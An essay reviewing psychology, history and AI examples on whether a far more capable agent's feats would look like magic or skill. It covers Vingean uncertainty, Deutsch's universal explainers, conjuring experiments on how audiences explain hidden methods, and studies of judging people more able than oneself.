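# Would a Much Smarter Agent's Achievements Look Like Magic or Like Skill? Evidence from Psychology, History and Machines

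## What it means for an achievement to look like magic

People often have to deal with others far more capable than themselves, such as a chess grandmaster, a great mathematician, an institution with thousands of staff or, lately, a machine. Writers disagree about how a very large gap in ability looks to the less capable side. Some think it looks like magic, meaning that observers see a feat, cannot say how anyone did it, and feel that it contradicts their beliefs about what is possible. Others think it looks like skill at scale, meaning more of ordinary things like speed, memory, practice, breadth or people at work.

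The disagreement matters in practice because of superintelligence, or AI much smarter than any human. If its achievements would look like magic, people may be unable to judge its plans before it carries them out, but people might keep up, slowly and with help, if the achievements would look like skill.

"Magic" covers several different failures on the observer's part, and four tests pull them apart.

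- Prediction: could the observers have said beforehand what the more capable agent would do?
- Recognition: on seeing the feat, can they tell that it is an achievement?
- Comprehension: once someone shows them how the agent did it, can they follow, and how long does that take?
- Attribution: what cause do they credit? It may be skill, resources, cheating, a special gift or a supernatural power.

A feat can fail one of these and pass the rest. Suppose a train passenger has spent half an hour stuck on an old crossword clue, "Gegs (9,4)", when the stranger in the next seat glances over and says "scrambled eggs". The passenger could not have predicted that answer, but knows at once that it is right, sees why within a second or two (the letters of "eggs" are out of order, and the numbers give the lengths of the two words), and assumes that the stranger does a lot of crosswords. Only prediction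 failed here, but if the stranger had been interpreting a phone call from Finnish into Korean, a passenger who knew neither language could not have told a brilliant translation from a poor one, and recognition would have failed too.

### Clarke's law and Kac's magicians

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote the best-known sentence on the subject: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." It first appeared in a letter to the journal *Science* in January 1968, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Clarke's Laws*, and Clarke made it the third of his three laws in the 1973 revision of his book *Profiles of the Future*. The idea is older than Clarke's wording, as the University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law* points out.

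Clarke's third law is hard to test. He didn't specify who must be unable to tell the technology from magic, or for how long. The word "sufficiently" also protects the law from counterexamples, since any device that fails to mystify can be dismissed as not advanced enough. His first law is easier to prove wrong. He wrote that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, the scientist is very probably wrong. In physics and mathematics, he counted anyone over 30 as elderly. If Clarke was right, even an expert's feeling that a feat breaks the rules is weak evidence that it does.

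Clarke had technology in mind, but the mathematician Mark Kac drew a similar distinction between people. In the introduction to his autobiography, *Enigmas of Chance* (1985), Kac divided geniuses into the "ordinary" and the "magicians". An ordinary genius is someone the rest of us would equal if we were "only many times better". Once we understand what an ordinary genius has done, we feel certain that we could have done it too. Even when we understand what a magician has done, the process behind it stays "completely dark". Kac's example of an ordinary genius was the physicist Hans Bethe, and his example of a magician was Richard Feynman, as The Marginalian's *Probability Theory Pioneer Mark Kac on the Duality of the Creative Life* (2016) reports.

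Kac wrote that magicians are, in mathematical jargon, in the "orthogonal complement" of where we are. If we represent everything we can do as a flat plane, each ability is an arrow *v* lying in it. An ordinary genius has the arrow *cv* for some large number *c*, which points in the same direction but is much longer. A magician's arrow *w* is at right angles to the whole plane, so no value of *c* turns *cv* into *w*, which means that no amount of the abilities we already have would let us do what a magician does.

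Kac's magicians are people whose process stays hidden even from those who understand the result. He concluded that they seldom, if ever, have students, because nobody can emulate them. But others might still be able to learn a method that its user cannot explain. *GeniusAndComplexity* (1999), an entry in an online journal, raises the possibility that magicians use non-verbal ways of thinking that others could pick up by study. It also questions the other half of Kac's division, the people who are "many times better" than the rest of us. Some mental processes may grow exponentially harder with the size of the problem, in which case no realistic increase in speed would be enough to perform them, and being "many times better" would have to involve more than thinking faster.

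Whether or not Kac's division is good psychology, it shows that following an achievement is different from understanding how someone thought of it. A reader can check every line of a proof and still have no idea how anyone came up with it.

### Moves nobody can predict, a win everybody can

Kac was describing finished work. The novelist Vernor Vinge met the same difficulty in predicting what a smarter mind would do, when he tried to write something like the story of the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned it down: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To work out exactly what a much smarter character would do, an author would already have to be that smart.

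Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warnings about superintelligent AI, developed the point on Arbital, an online reference work, under the term "Vingean uncertainty". It means being unsure what a smarter agent will do while being confident of the outcome it will reach. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the standard example of an ordinary player facing Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If the player could predict each of Deep Blue's moves, the player could play just as well by making those moves. The player therefore can't predict the moves, but can still correctly expect to lose.

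A person can predict where an agent's steps will lead without being able to predict any of the steps. Arbital illustrates this with a second, imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the human, having no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random, with those same probabilities. The human's forecast for the next move is therefore the same against either opponent, but the human expects to lose the game to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

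A surprising move also means opposite things from Deep Blue and RandomBlue. Deep Blue chooses the move with the highest expected value by its own estimate, EU. If it plays *z* when the human expected *x*, it must have found EU[*z*] > EU[*x*], most likely because *z* is better than any move the human had noticed. That is bad news for the human, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad move. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could follow every line of play to the end and derive the result from the moves. A human cannot, so their belief about the result has to rest on knowing that Deep Blue selects moves for winning and is good at it.

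Arbital acknowledges limits to the argument. Unpredictability alone proves nothing about ability, since a program may surprise people by searching in places they find awkward while being worse than they are overall. The effect also disappears in a small enough domain. In tic-tac-toe, for example, anyone who has learned the simple strategy can always force a draw, so even a flawless opponent has no advantage over them.

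### The air conditioner

A beaten chess player still knows the rules and can recognise checkmate. Yudkowsky's stronger claim is about agents that know rules we do not. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for an agent's ability to use facts we lack to form plans we would not recognise in advance as workable.

*Strong uncontainability* gives the fullest version of the home-cooling example. Someone from the 10th century who was asked how people of the 20th might cool a house could make sensible suggestions, such as building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but would not suggest an air conditioner. Even an exact blueprint would not help, because they would not know how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor, and so would have no reason to expect this arrangement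 of metal to cool anything.

In this case people fail to recognize the plan, though they would easily recognize the result, because anyone can feel the cold air once the machine is on. That is little help to a person who has to approve a plan before anyone carries it out.

How far the claim extends depends on the domain. It is more plausible in rich, poorly understood domains, above all human psychology, where past discoveries have often been surprising. History also supports it, since people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, and it would be odd if we were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. But some domains, such as chemistry, do look well understood. On present knowledge, no agent, however smart, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations,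 is weaker evidence of a limit on what such an agent could do, because their absence would be even harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible.

The air conditioner is a slightly awkward example, however, because the people of the two centuries had the same kind of brain. They were separated by a thousand years of discoveries by a great many people, which is close to skill accumulated on a large scale, and a patient teacher could presumably have closed the gap. *Strong uncontainability* poses a harder case as an open question, asking whether a superintelligence could have abilities that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them used, as nobody could explain the air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

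### Deutsch: whatever can be explained can be explained to us

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, disagrees with the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may lie beyond human brains just as quantum theory lies beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity*, reproduced in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch considers two things Rees could mean by the brain's "capacity". If he means speed and memory, people can extend theirs with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If he means a limit that no added speed or memory would overcome, he is claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch considers equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural.

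The first half rests on a result from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and storage. Deutsch told Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, that brains are universal in this sense, so the only hardware limits on human thought are speed and memory. Even a special piece of brain for some alien form of insight would only compute which signals to send, and an artificial part could do the same.

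Patel objected that humans already differ enormously. More than a fifth of Americans in one literacy survey could not do tasks such as totaling a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that, barring brain damage, they could all in principle explain quantum computing. He said they lack software, meaning concepts and the motive to acquire them, and might first have to learn a good part of a culture. His answer is consistent, but it defines "can understand" so broadly that almost no observed failure to understand could count against it.

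Readers of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* disputed the step from computing to understanding. One wrote that with unlimited paper and time they could probably compute A(5,5), a value of the very fast-growing Ackermann function, by following the rules, but would understand it no better afterward. Another accepted that an augmented future self might understand anything, but denied that this self could explain it to the present one, any more than an adult can explain to a kindergartner what group theory implies for semiconductors. *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, in Scientific American, argues from biology that natural selection designed human beings to reproduce, so we should expect their understanding to have limits.

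Deutsch and Yudkowsky disagree less than they first appear to. Deutsch's argument is about what people can comprehend given unlimited time. It does not imply that people could predict a smarter agent or see in advance that its plan would work, and the example of the 10th-century householder does not contradict it. The two views conflict over the example of the chimpanzee.

### Caplan: believing it on sight

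In a 2013 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan granted that one can imagine a mind that makes itself smarter and smarter until lesser minds cannot understand it, but he doubted that this would happen. He argued that smart creatures show no tendency to raise their own intelligence, since people with high IQs, including intelligence researchers, do not get smarter. He also argued that self-reinforcing processes in the real world level off. He added, "I'll believe it when I see it." Commenters replied that people cannot edit their own brains, while a program might edit its own code, and that a process can level off far above human intelligence.

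After ChatGPT scored a D on his autumn 2022 labour economics midterm, Caplan bet publicly that no AI would earn A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. About three months later, OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, an A. Caplan would not have been surprised by a C, but he wrote of this result in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, "Base rates have clearly failed me."

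The episode separates the four tests. Prediction failed badly. Recognition was easy because Caplan had written the marking scheme, and he had no trouble following the answers. Attribution took two attempts. Caplan first thought that his blog post about the exam might have got into the training data. He then tried an exam from an all-new course, and concluded that GPT-4 was "the real deal" when it got the top score (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, 2023).

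An undergraduate economics exam does not test his two arguments about self-improvement. But he later wrote in *AGI Will Be Just Like Subservience Except* about artificial general intelligences with "superhuman abilities", which he expects them to use to serve their owners obediently. He also repeated his offer to bet against the end of the world.

### A low threshold for magic

The pseudonymous writer Expertium takes a position between these in the essay *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* (2025). Expertium accepts that no intelligence can override the laws of physics, but argues that people call much lesser feats magic, including some that other humans can already perform.

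Expertium gives five examples of surprising human achievements and argues that a superintelligence will surprise us more. Trevor Rainbolt, who guesses where photographs were taken, worked out that a picture of plain blue sky was taken in Indonesia. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a 19-foot sheet after a 20-minute helicopter flight, with the right number of floors and windows. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen has played ten people at once while blindfolded. The FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers by phone to surrender.

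In most of their objections, readers accepted the feats but disputed what caused them. Guzmán had resources, since his brother ran the cartel and associates brought suitcases of cash to bribe the prison staff. Expertium agreed that he had money but thought it made little difference. Voss may have persuaded the robbers to do what was already in their interest, since surrounded hostage-takers in the United States fare badly if they fight. One reader wrote that blindfold chess uses the same skill as reading many moves ahead, and that players who try it are sometimes surprised at how easy it is.

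A broader complaint was that each of these people is extraordinary at one narrow skill, after long experience of it, which is poor evidence about intelligence in general. Nobody finds it magical when a camera records a skyline or a chess program beats Carlsen, but we are impressed when a human brain does such things. The best answer in the thread was that an AI might have all these skills at once and run many copies of itself. Another reader replied that this assumes most of the conclusion, because the essay names nobody who has several of the skills.

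Selection can also make skill look like magic. One commenter said the eight-minute Rainbolt video was a heavily cherry-picked set of his guesses and recommended his second channel as a fairer sample. Rainbolt attributes his skill largely to deliberate practice, and dozens of players are better than he is. Someone who watches only the video sees him get the right answer from a patch of blue sky, but doesn't see the hours of study or the wrong guesses.

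## Conjuring experiments: how audiences explain a hidden method

Nobody can say exactly how much talent and practice each contributed to Rainbolt's guesses, so it is hard to check whether people are right to credit one or the other. Conjuring is easier to study because the performer knows how the trick works. If a spectator attributes a card trick to telepathy, an experimenter can mark the answer wrong.

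Psychologists who study conjuring distinguish the effect, what the spectator experiences, from the method, how the trick works. In a simple coin trick, the effect is that a coin vanishes on its way from one hand to the other, and the method is that it never left the first hand. Kuhn, Amlani and Rensink argue in *Towards a science of magic* (2008) that a trick succeeds when the spectator experiences the effect while unaware of the method. Lan, Mohr and colleagues emphasise in *Fake science* (2018) that a feat also looks like magic because it conflicts with what people believe possible.

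None of this requires the magician to be quicker or cleverer than the audience. Kuhn, Amlani and Rensink reject the saying that the hand is quicker than the eye, because magicians make most of their secret moves at normal speed. They describe a trick in which a magician makes a cigarette disappear by dropping it into his lap. He drops it from about 15 centimetres above the table, in full view, while looking at his other hand and snapping his fingers. Most observers miss the drop, and where they are looking doesn't affect whether they see it.

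### The ball that never left the hand

In the vanishing ball trick, a magician throws a ball into the air and catches it twice, then only pretends to throw it, keeping it in his palm. Kuhn and Land, in *There's more to magic than meets the eye* (2006), filmed two versions that differed only in the fake throw. The magician's head and eyes followed an imaginary ball upwards in one version, while in the other he looked at the hand hiding the ball. Jarrett, in *Magic trick fools us but not our eyes* (2006), reports that the experiment had 38 participants, half for each version.

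Sixty-eight percent of those who saw the magician look up reported that the ball had risen towards the top of the screen, compared with 32% of those who saw him look at his hand. (The article's summary gives 63%, which matches neither group.) The people who reported this remembered it vividly, and typically thought that somebody out of shot had caught the ball.

Kuhn and Land also recorded eye movements. Most participants believed they had watched the ball throughout, but they often glanced at the magician's face to see where the ball was going. On the real throws, they then looked up at the ball. On the fake throw, only five of the 19 people watching the more deceptive version looked at the space above the magician's head, where many of them later said the ball had been.

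These viewers gave the trick an ordinary explanation, a hidden catcher, but they were explaining an event that never happened. Any eyewitness account of an astonishing feat calls for caution for the same reason, since even an honest and sensible witness may be trying to explain something that didn't happen.

### Psychic or magician?

Around 1980 the psychologists Barry Singer and Victor Benassi, of California State University, tested whether it helps an audience to know that a performer is a magician. Their student accomplice, Craig Reynolds, wore a choir robe and performed for a series of classes, reading messages while blindfolded and bending a metal bar by stroking it. The teacher had suggested to some classes that Reynolds was psychic, and to others that he would only do tricks.

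The Christian Science Monitor's *Cherished beliefs* (1981) reported that 58 to 77% of the students in class after class were convinced of the performer's powers, and that the tendency appeared even when the teacher had announced only stage magic. A later review, *Conjuring cognition*, puts the share at around a third among students who expected a magician, which is still large given what they had been told. The two figures are compatible if the newspaper's range comes mostly from classes that were not told to expect a magician.

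*Priming psychic and conjuring abilities of a magic demonstration influences event interpretation* (Mohr, Koutrakis and Kuhn, 2015) reports a more controlled version with 91 first-year psychology students at Goldsmiths in London. All watched the same performance in the same room. A volunteer wrote the names of five living people and one dead person on slips of paper, and the performer stood a lit candle on each slip. The volunteer blew the candles out, and about 20 seconds later the one on the dead person's name relit itself. Before the performance, half the students had read in their booklets that the performer was a professional magician, and the other half that he had worked as a psychic for several years.

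Afterwards the students rated possible explanations from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The study gives average ratings, so it doesn't show what share of each group believed in the spirit.

| Students who read that he was | "Psychic powers" | "Ordinary magic trickery" |
|---|---|---|
| a psychic | 2.82 | 5.02 |
| a magician | 2.11 | 5.89 |

The introduction changed each rating by less than a point, and both groups strongly favoured trickery as the explanation. The performance also didn't increase the students' general belief in the paranormal.

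Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues (2018), in *Magic Performances*, wanted a more convincing demonstration than a self-lighting candle, which looks like something from a magic shop. They developed one over three Goldsmiths classes. The first class, of 49 students, saw card tricks and a key that seemed to move by itself, and said they weren't very impressed. The next two classes, of 89 and 123, saw a different magician who used almost no props. He read volunteers' "auras" to name the colours they had chosen on a die, and in the first of these two classes he deliberately got two out of five wrong. He then pretended to contact a dead relative of a woman apparently chosen by a random ballot. She was an accomplice, and the researchers had rigged the ballot. He said her father's name was Zack, when it was supposedly Jack, and she acted increasingly upset as he got further details right.

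This time the introduction made no measurable difference, but students who saw the séance rated psychic powers about 1.1 points higher than those who saw the card tricks. The change of magician may account for some of that gap.

The introduction failed for at least two possible reasons. Before anyone opened a booklet, the experimenter had told the whole room that the man had passed eight out of ten preliminary tests of psychic ability, so the students who then read that he was a magician had conflicting accounts from the same university. Many students also saw no need to choose between the two explanations, and 96 of the 261 agreed both that he had used psychic powers and that he had used trickery.

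The séance was more persuasive still at a Swiss university, where the performer and his accomplice acted as though they were uncomfortable on stage. *Talking to the dead in the classroom* (Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues, 2020) did not compare introductions. About 65% of the students gave ratings that favoured a psychic explanation, and only about a tenth favoured conjuring. These ratings overstate how sure the students were. When the researchers coded 385 students' descriptions of their reactions, 120 plainly described a psychic, 60 plainly described a conjuror and 167 expressed doubt.

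People's existing beliefs also matter. In *Magic Performances* and the other classroom studies, students who believed more in the paranormal beforehand gave higher psychic ratings afterwards. The pattern is starker in *Magic and memory*, where 180 people watched a video of a key bending. Of the 88 believers, 20 said something paranormal had happened, compared with 3 of the 92 disbelievers.

### Why "it's a trick" is not enough

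Kuhn, Ortega and colleagues (2022), in *Experiencing misinformation*, found a kind of warning that did work. They staged the séance for sixth-formers at a university open day and randomly assigned them to three groups of 71 to 77. One group had no warning. Another read that the performer was "not a real psychic but a professional magician". The third read this too, and also that he would use accomplices, general statements that fit almost anyone, and electronic dice.

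Both warnings made the students readier to agree that the performer had used trickery, but only the detailed one clearly reduced their belief that he had used psychic powers. Students who received no warning believed more strongly in psychic phenomena after the show than before it, and the detailed warning prevented this increase. The simple warning's results fell in between. The difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant, so the evidence is only suggestive.

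Kuhn and colleagues think that students who know only that the man is a magician hold two explanations at once. "It's a trick" explains the performance in general, but not how he knew about the woman's father. Each detail it leaves unexplained makes the other explanation slightly more convincing. When the performer and his accomplice admitted the deception, most of the audience were astonished, although two of the three groups had read beforehand that he was a magician.

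Explaining the method afterwards helps too. In a second experiment, with 125 students, belief in psychic phenomena fell sharply after the researchers revealed how the séance worked, and it had not recovered among the 78 who answered again a week later. The first measurement came after the séance, so part of the fall may only have reversed a rise that the séance caused. Singer and Benassi had found their students much harder to persuade. According to The Christian Science Monitor, no amount of explanation changed more than a few minds, though they had asked about one man's powers, not psychic phenomena in general.

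### Tricks that pass for skill

The audiences described so far mistook a trick for a supernatural power. Audiences also make the more respectable mistake of taking a trick for psychological skill. Some modern magicians, such as Derren Brown in Britain, present conjuring as applied psychology. They claim to read body language or plant suggestions, where a Victorian medium would have claimed to consult spirits.

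Lan and colleagues tried this on 90 psychology undergraduates at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The students' lecturer hid a coin in one hand four times, and a performer named the correct hand each time. Someone guessing blindly would do this one time in 16. The performer said he was using suggestion, fleeting facial expressions and tiny muscle movements, but he was using a conjuring device that located the coin. Half of the students had read that he came from the university's magic association and half that he came from a psychology association.

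Again the introduction made no difference. Both groups rated psychological skill as the best explanation, followed by trickery, with psychic powers and miracles far behind. After the show, they were also more confident that people could use such techniques in other situations, although the techniques are generally unreliable.

These students gave a natural explanation in the vocabulary of their own subject, so they would have done well on a test of superstition, but their explanation was wrong. Although "He reads tiny facial movements" sounds like a mechanism, none of them could have used it to find the coin. An audience that calls a feat skill therefore doesn't necessarily understand it any better than one that calls it magic.

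A plausible wrong answer can also stop people from looking for the right one. Magicians exploit this with a technique they call the false solution. They let the audience suspect one method, and reveal that it is wrong only when it is too late to spot the real one. Kuhn, Amlani and Rensink connect this with the Einstellung effect from problem-solving research, in which people who already have one idea in mind often fail to consider others. The psychologists Cyril Thomas and André Didierjean tested the false solution and found that it can keep viewers from discovering how a trick works.

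### Labour nobody thinks of

The magician Teller, of the duo Penn & Teller, says audiences also go wrong because they underestimate how much labour a performer will put into a trick. In the Goldsmiths séance, for example, the researchers needed a professional magician, a special die, a rigged ballot, an invented dead father and a woman who could act out her grief in front of her classmates, all to fool a lecture room for a few minutes. A student might well consider fraud but dismiss it, thinking nobody would go to so much trouble.

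The performer doesn't have to do all the work. Kuhn, Amlani and Rensink compare each performance to an experiment, in which a magician learns what the audience notices and changes the trick accordingly. Magicians pass on what they learn, so a beginner may be using the results of several generations of trial and error. Some tricks also need little dexterity. *The Other Side of Magic* describes many whose crucial elements are "essentially self-working", because they depend on how people automatically perceive and reason about hidden things. A spectator who credits such a trick to years of finger exercises is making a reasonable guess but overestimating the performer.

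This is skill at scale that looks like magic only because most of the effort is hidden. An observer faced with an apparently impossible feat can ask how much time, money and help it would take to do it by ordinary means.

### From the lecture room to real differences in ability

The experiments are good evidence about how people explain a concealed method, but much weaker evidence about how they respond to a method that is in plain view but too difficult for them. A conjuror knows something that the audience doesn't, but need not be any more capable. Once the accomplice confesses, everyone understands the séance within seconds, and most could help stage the next one. Deep Blue had no such secret, and its opponent could see every move on the board and still lose. The detailed warning that worked so well was only a few lines long, and nobody has shown that an explanation would have the same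 effect if it took years of study to follow.

The conditions also favoured the performer. The audience saw each show once, in silence, at a university whose staff had often vouched for him. People who deal with a more capable person or machine can usually discuss what they saw and ask to see it again. Kuhn, Amlani and Rensink report that repetition makes observers more likely to detect a method, though some tricks still work when repeated. *Where science and magic meet* argues more broadly that advocates of the research programme have never explained how or why anyone would build a scientific theory of magic.

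Scientists have fallen for magicians' tricks too, so the students' inexperience may not explain the results. In the early 1980s two young magicians, Mike Edwards and Steve Shaw, suggested a hoax on psychical researchers to James Randi, a magician who exposed fraudulent psychics. AIPR's *Project Alpha Papers* recounts that Randi chose as his main target a laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis, set up specifically to study psychic powers. A doctorate in physics includes no training in magicians' methods, and a reviewer of one of Randi's books, in Reason's *Paranormal Trickery*, remarked that a demonstration could mystify a layman with a PhD and be old hat to a magician.

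## Experiments on judging people more able than oneself

Psychologists have used ordinary exams to study observers who lack a skill, not just knowledge of a secret. Weak and strong students judge the same answers, and only the experimenter has the answer key.

### Marking other people's tests

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. For each question, the students either marked an underlined phrase as correct or chose one of four rewordings to replace it. Afterwards they estimated their score and the percentage of classmates they had beaten.

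Four to six weeks later, the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter came back to mark five classmates' tests. The five tests had the same average and spread of scores as the whole class's, and the researchers told the students this. The researchers compared each student's marks with the true scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the marks tracked the scores perfectly, and guessing would give a correlation of about 0 on average. The correlation averaged 0.66 in the top group and 0.37 in the bottom group.

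The markers then saw their own tests again and could revise their estimates.

| | Before marking | After marking | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter: percentile | 61 | 65 | 10 |
| Bottom quarter: correct answers | 12.9 | 13.7 | 9.2 |
| Top quarter: percentile | 70 | 80 | 89 |
| Top quarter: correct answers | 16.9 | 16.6 | 16.4 |

Only the top students learned anything measurable. They already knew roughly how many answers they had right, but had assumed that their classmates did about as well, and marking some worse tests corrected this. The bottom students had just read answers that were mostly better than their own, but if anything they raised their estimates, and the change was small enough to be due to chance.

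The weaker students had trouble recognising correct answers. A student who believes in a wrong rule of grammar, for example, will presumably mark a correct answer as a mistake. Kruger and Dunning quote the psychologist Richard Nisbett, who said of his colleague Amos Tversky that the quicker you realised Tversky was smarter than you, the smarter you must be. The weaker students still had some idea of which tests were better, since a correlation of 0.37 is well above zero.

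In another experiment, 140 students tried ten logic puzzles. In a typical one, you see four cards marked A, 7, B and 4, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Turning over the 7 is tempting, but nothing on its other side could break the rule. Students in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 puzzles on average and thought they had solved 5.5.

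Half of the 140 students, chosen at random, then spent about ten minutes on a training packet, while the others did something unrelated. The 19 trained students from the bottom quarter lowered their average estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the 18 untrained ones raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Ten minutes of training was enough to make people see their mistakes, but it also taught them how to solve the puzzles.

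### How much of this is regression to the mean?

Much of the evidence for the popular version of these findings, that unintelligent people lack the intelligence to recognize it, has a more mundane explanation. That version is usually called the Dunning–Kruger effect.

Suppose every student had no idea how they had done and guessed the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by more than 50 points. The top quarter, at about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by a little over 20. In the grammar study, the actual errors were about 50 and 19. This pattern can therefore appear even if neither weak nor strong students have any insight into their own work.

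Kruger and Dunning had considered regression to the mean, the tendency of uncertain estimates to fall closer to the middle than the truth does. They argued that it should produce errors of similar size at both ends. That is right if the guesses cluster around the 50th percentile, but people usually place themselves higher, which makes the errors larger at the bottom. Where people place themselves depends on the task. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated an older experiment with 756 American online workers and confirmed that people place themselves above average on easy abilities and below average on difficult ones. Using the same test score to sort students into quarters and to measure how wrong they were about themselves is also a problem, because some students land in the bottom quarter through bad luck on the day,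 and their luck then counts as overconfidence.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for signs that these problems couldn't produce. They had 929 members of the public rate their own intelligence and take a standard test of abstract reasoning. If less able people have less insight, their self-ratings should have larger errors than other people's, and a graph of self-ratings against test scores should curve. Instead, the errors were about the same size across the range of scores, and the relationship was essentially a straight line.

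In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023), the philosopher Avram Hiller objected to how the researchers had scored the self-ratings. Participants had marked one of 25 boxes, and the researchers had converted the boxes to IQ points in equal steps, so that box 20 became an IQ of 135, the 99th percentile. Hiller argued that someone who marks box 20 more likely means something like the 80th percentile, or an IQ of about 112. The conversion would shrink the overestimates of low scorers and inflate those of high scorers, which could hide the effect. Hiller did not reanalyse the data, and he acknowledged that his own reading of the boxes was also an assumption.

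McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, avoided both the boxes and the double use of one score. They measured the skill of 151 students and graduates on one set of visual puzzles, then gave them 90 more and asked after each how sure they were of their answer. The Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared again, but differences in insight did not produce it. Poor performers were less confident than good ones, by about as much as they should have been. They were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, though they used the information they had equally well.

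*A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021) found the same weakness in a much larger study, which repeated the grammar test and a logic test with about 3,500 online participants each. It compared two mathematical models of how people estimate their own scores. In the first, everybody is equally likely to be mistaken about whether an answer is right. In the second, low scorers are mistaken more often. The second model fitted better on both tests, but the differences were fairly small. In its best version for the logic test, someone with no correct answers misjudged 50% of their own answers, no better than chance, and someone with a perfect score misjudged 35%. For the grammar test, the figures were 45% and 35%.

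The idea that incompetent people are arrogant has not held up well as a general rule, though it may hold in some cases. *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments* (UCLA Anderson Review) describes research on tournament chess players who stayed overconfident despite years of accurate, public feedback. But *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people who know little about politics generally admit it.

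The evidence still supports the narrower claim that people who are worse at a task tend to be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. McIntosh and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a person without enough information to find the answer will usually lack the information to check it too. That is true of grammar, where finding and checking an answer both require knowing the same rules, but much less true of a crossword clue, whose answer can be obvious once someone says it. Grammar tests are therefore close to the worst case for recognition, and not every feat by a more able person should be assumed to be as hard to recognise.

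The criticisms also mostly concern how people rate themselves, so they largely don't apply to the experiment in which students marked their classmates' tests. But none of these later studies repeated that experiment, and the comparison of 0.37 with 0.66 is still based on 36 students.

### Who sounds as if they know?

Some newer experiments ask people to judge others from what they say rather than from their exam papers. In *How experts and novices judge other people’s knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) had 100 people describe pictures and take quizzes on the same subjects. Another 160 people read pairs of descriptions and guessed which writer had done better on the quiz. With only one description from each writer, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

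Readers who knew little about a subject judged a writer's knowledge by the number of specific statements, true or false. One writer correctly identified a picture of Stephen King but added, wrongly, that he wrote *Jurassic Park*. A reader who knows nothing about novelists would take that extra detail as a sign of knowledge. Readers who knew the subject counted such errors against the writer.

Counting the details a person offers works fairly well as long as most people who offer details know what they are talking about. It fails when the person is a confident bluffer, and a novice can't tell when this happens.

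General intelligence also seems to help with such judgments, but not much. In a German study, people watched short videos of 50 strangers reading a weather report and explaining symmetry. According to PsyPost's *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others*, most people can estimate a stranger's intelligence to some degree after a very short encounter. More intelligent judges were more accurate, but *The good judge of intelligence* reports no correlation above 0.23 between a judge's traits and accuracy. The most useful cues were how articulate the strangers were and what they said.

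### When a leader is too clever to follow

People can recognise that someone is brilliant without understanding what they say. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton included this possibility in a model of influence in groups, which he published in *Psychological Review* in 1985. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains the model and reports the first direct test of it.

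In a large group whose IQs follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 16, someone with an IQ of 100 outscores 50% of the group, someone with 116 outscores 84%, and someone with 132 outscores 98%. If being cleverer were all that mattered, a member's influence would depend on this share. Each extra 16 points would then add less influence, but a higher IQ would never reduce it.

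Simonton then assumed that people can follow someone only up to about 16 points above them. A member with an IQ of 108 can now influence only those between 92 and 108, who make up 38% of the group. Members with any other IQ can influence fewer people, because the band from 92 to 108 is centered on the middle of the curve, where people are most numerous.

Finally, he allowed for rivals. Anyone cleverer than the member may find fault with their ideas, so the model subtracts the share of such people:

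influence = [Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)]

Here *z* is how many standard deviations the member is above the group's mean, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the group below that point. The expression is largest when *z* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.19, which corresponds to an IQ of 119.

| Member's IQ | Less clever but able to follow | Cleverer than the member | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
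| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 130 | 16% | 3% | 13 |
| 145 | 3% | under 1% | 3 |

Hardly anyone in the group can correct a member with an IQ of 145, but hardly anyone can understand them either. The best IQ for a leader rises with the group's average, so by this calculation the same person is best suited to lead a group averaging about 126.

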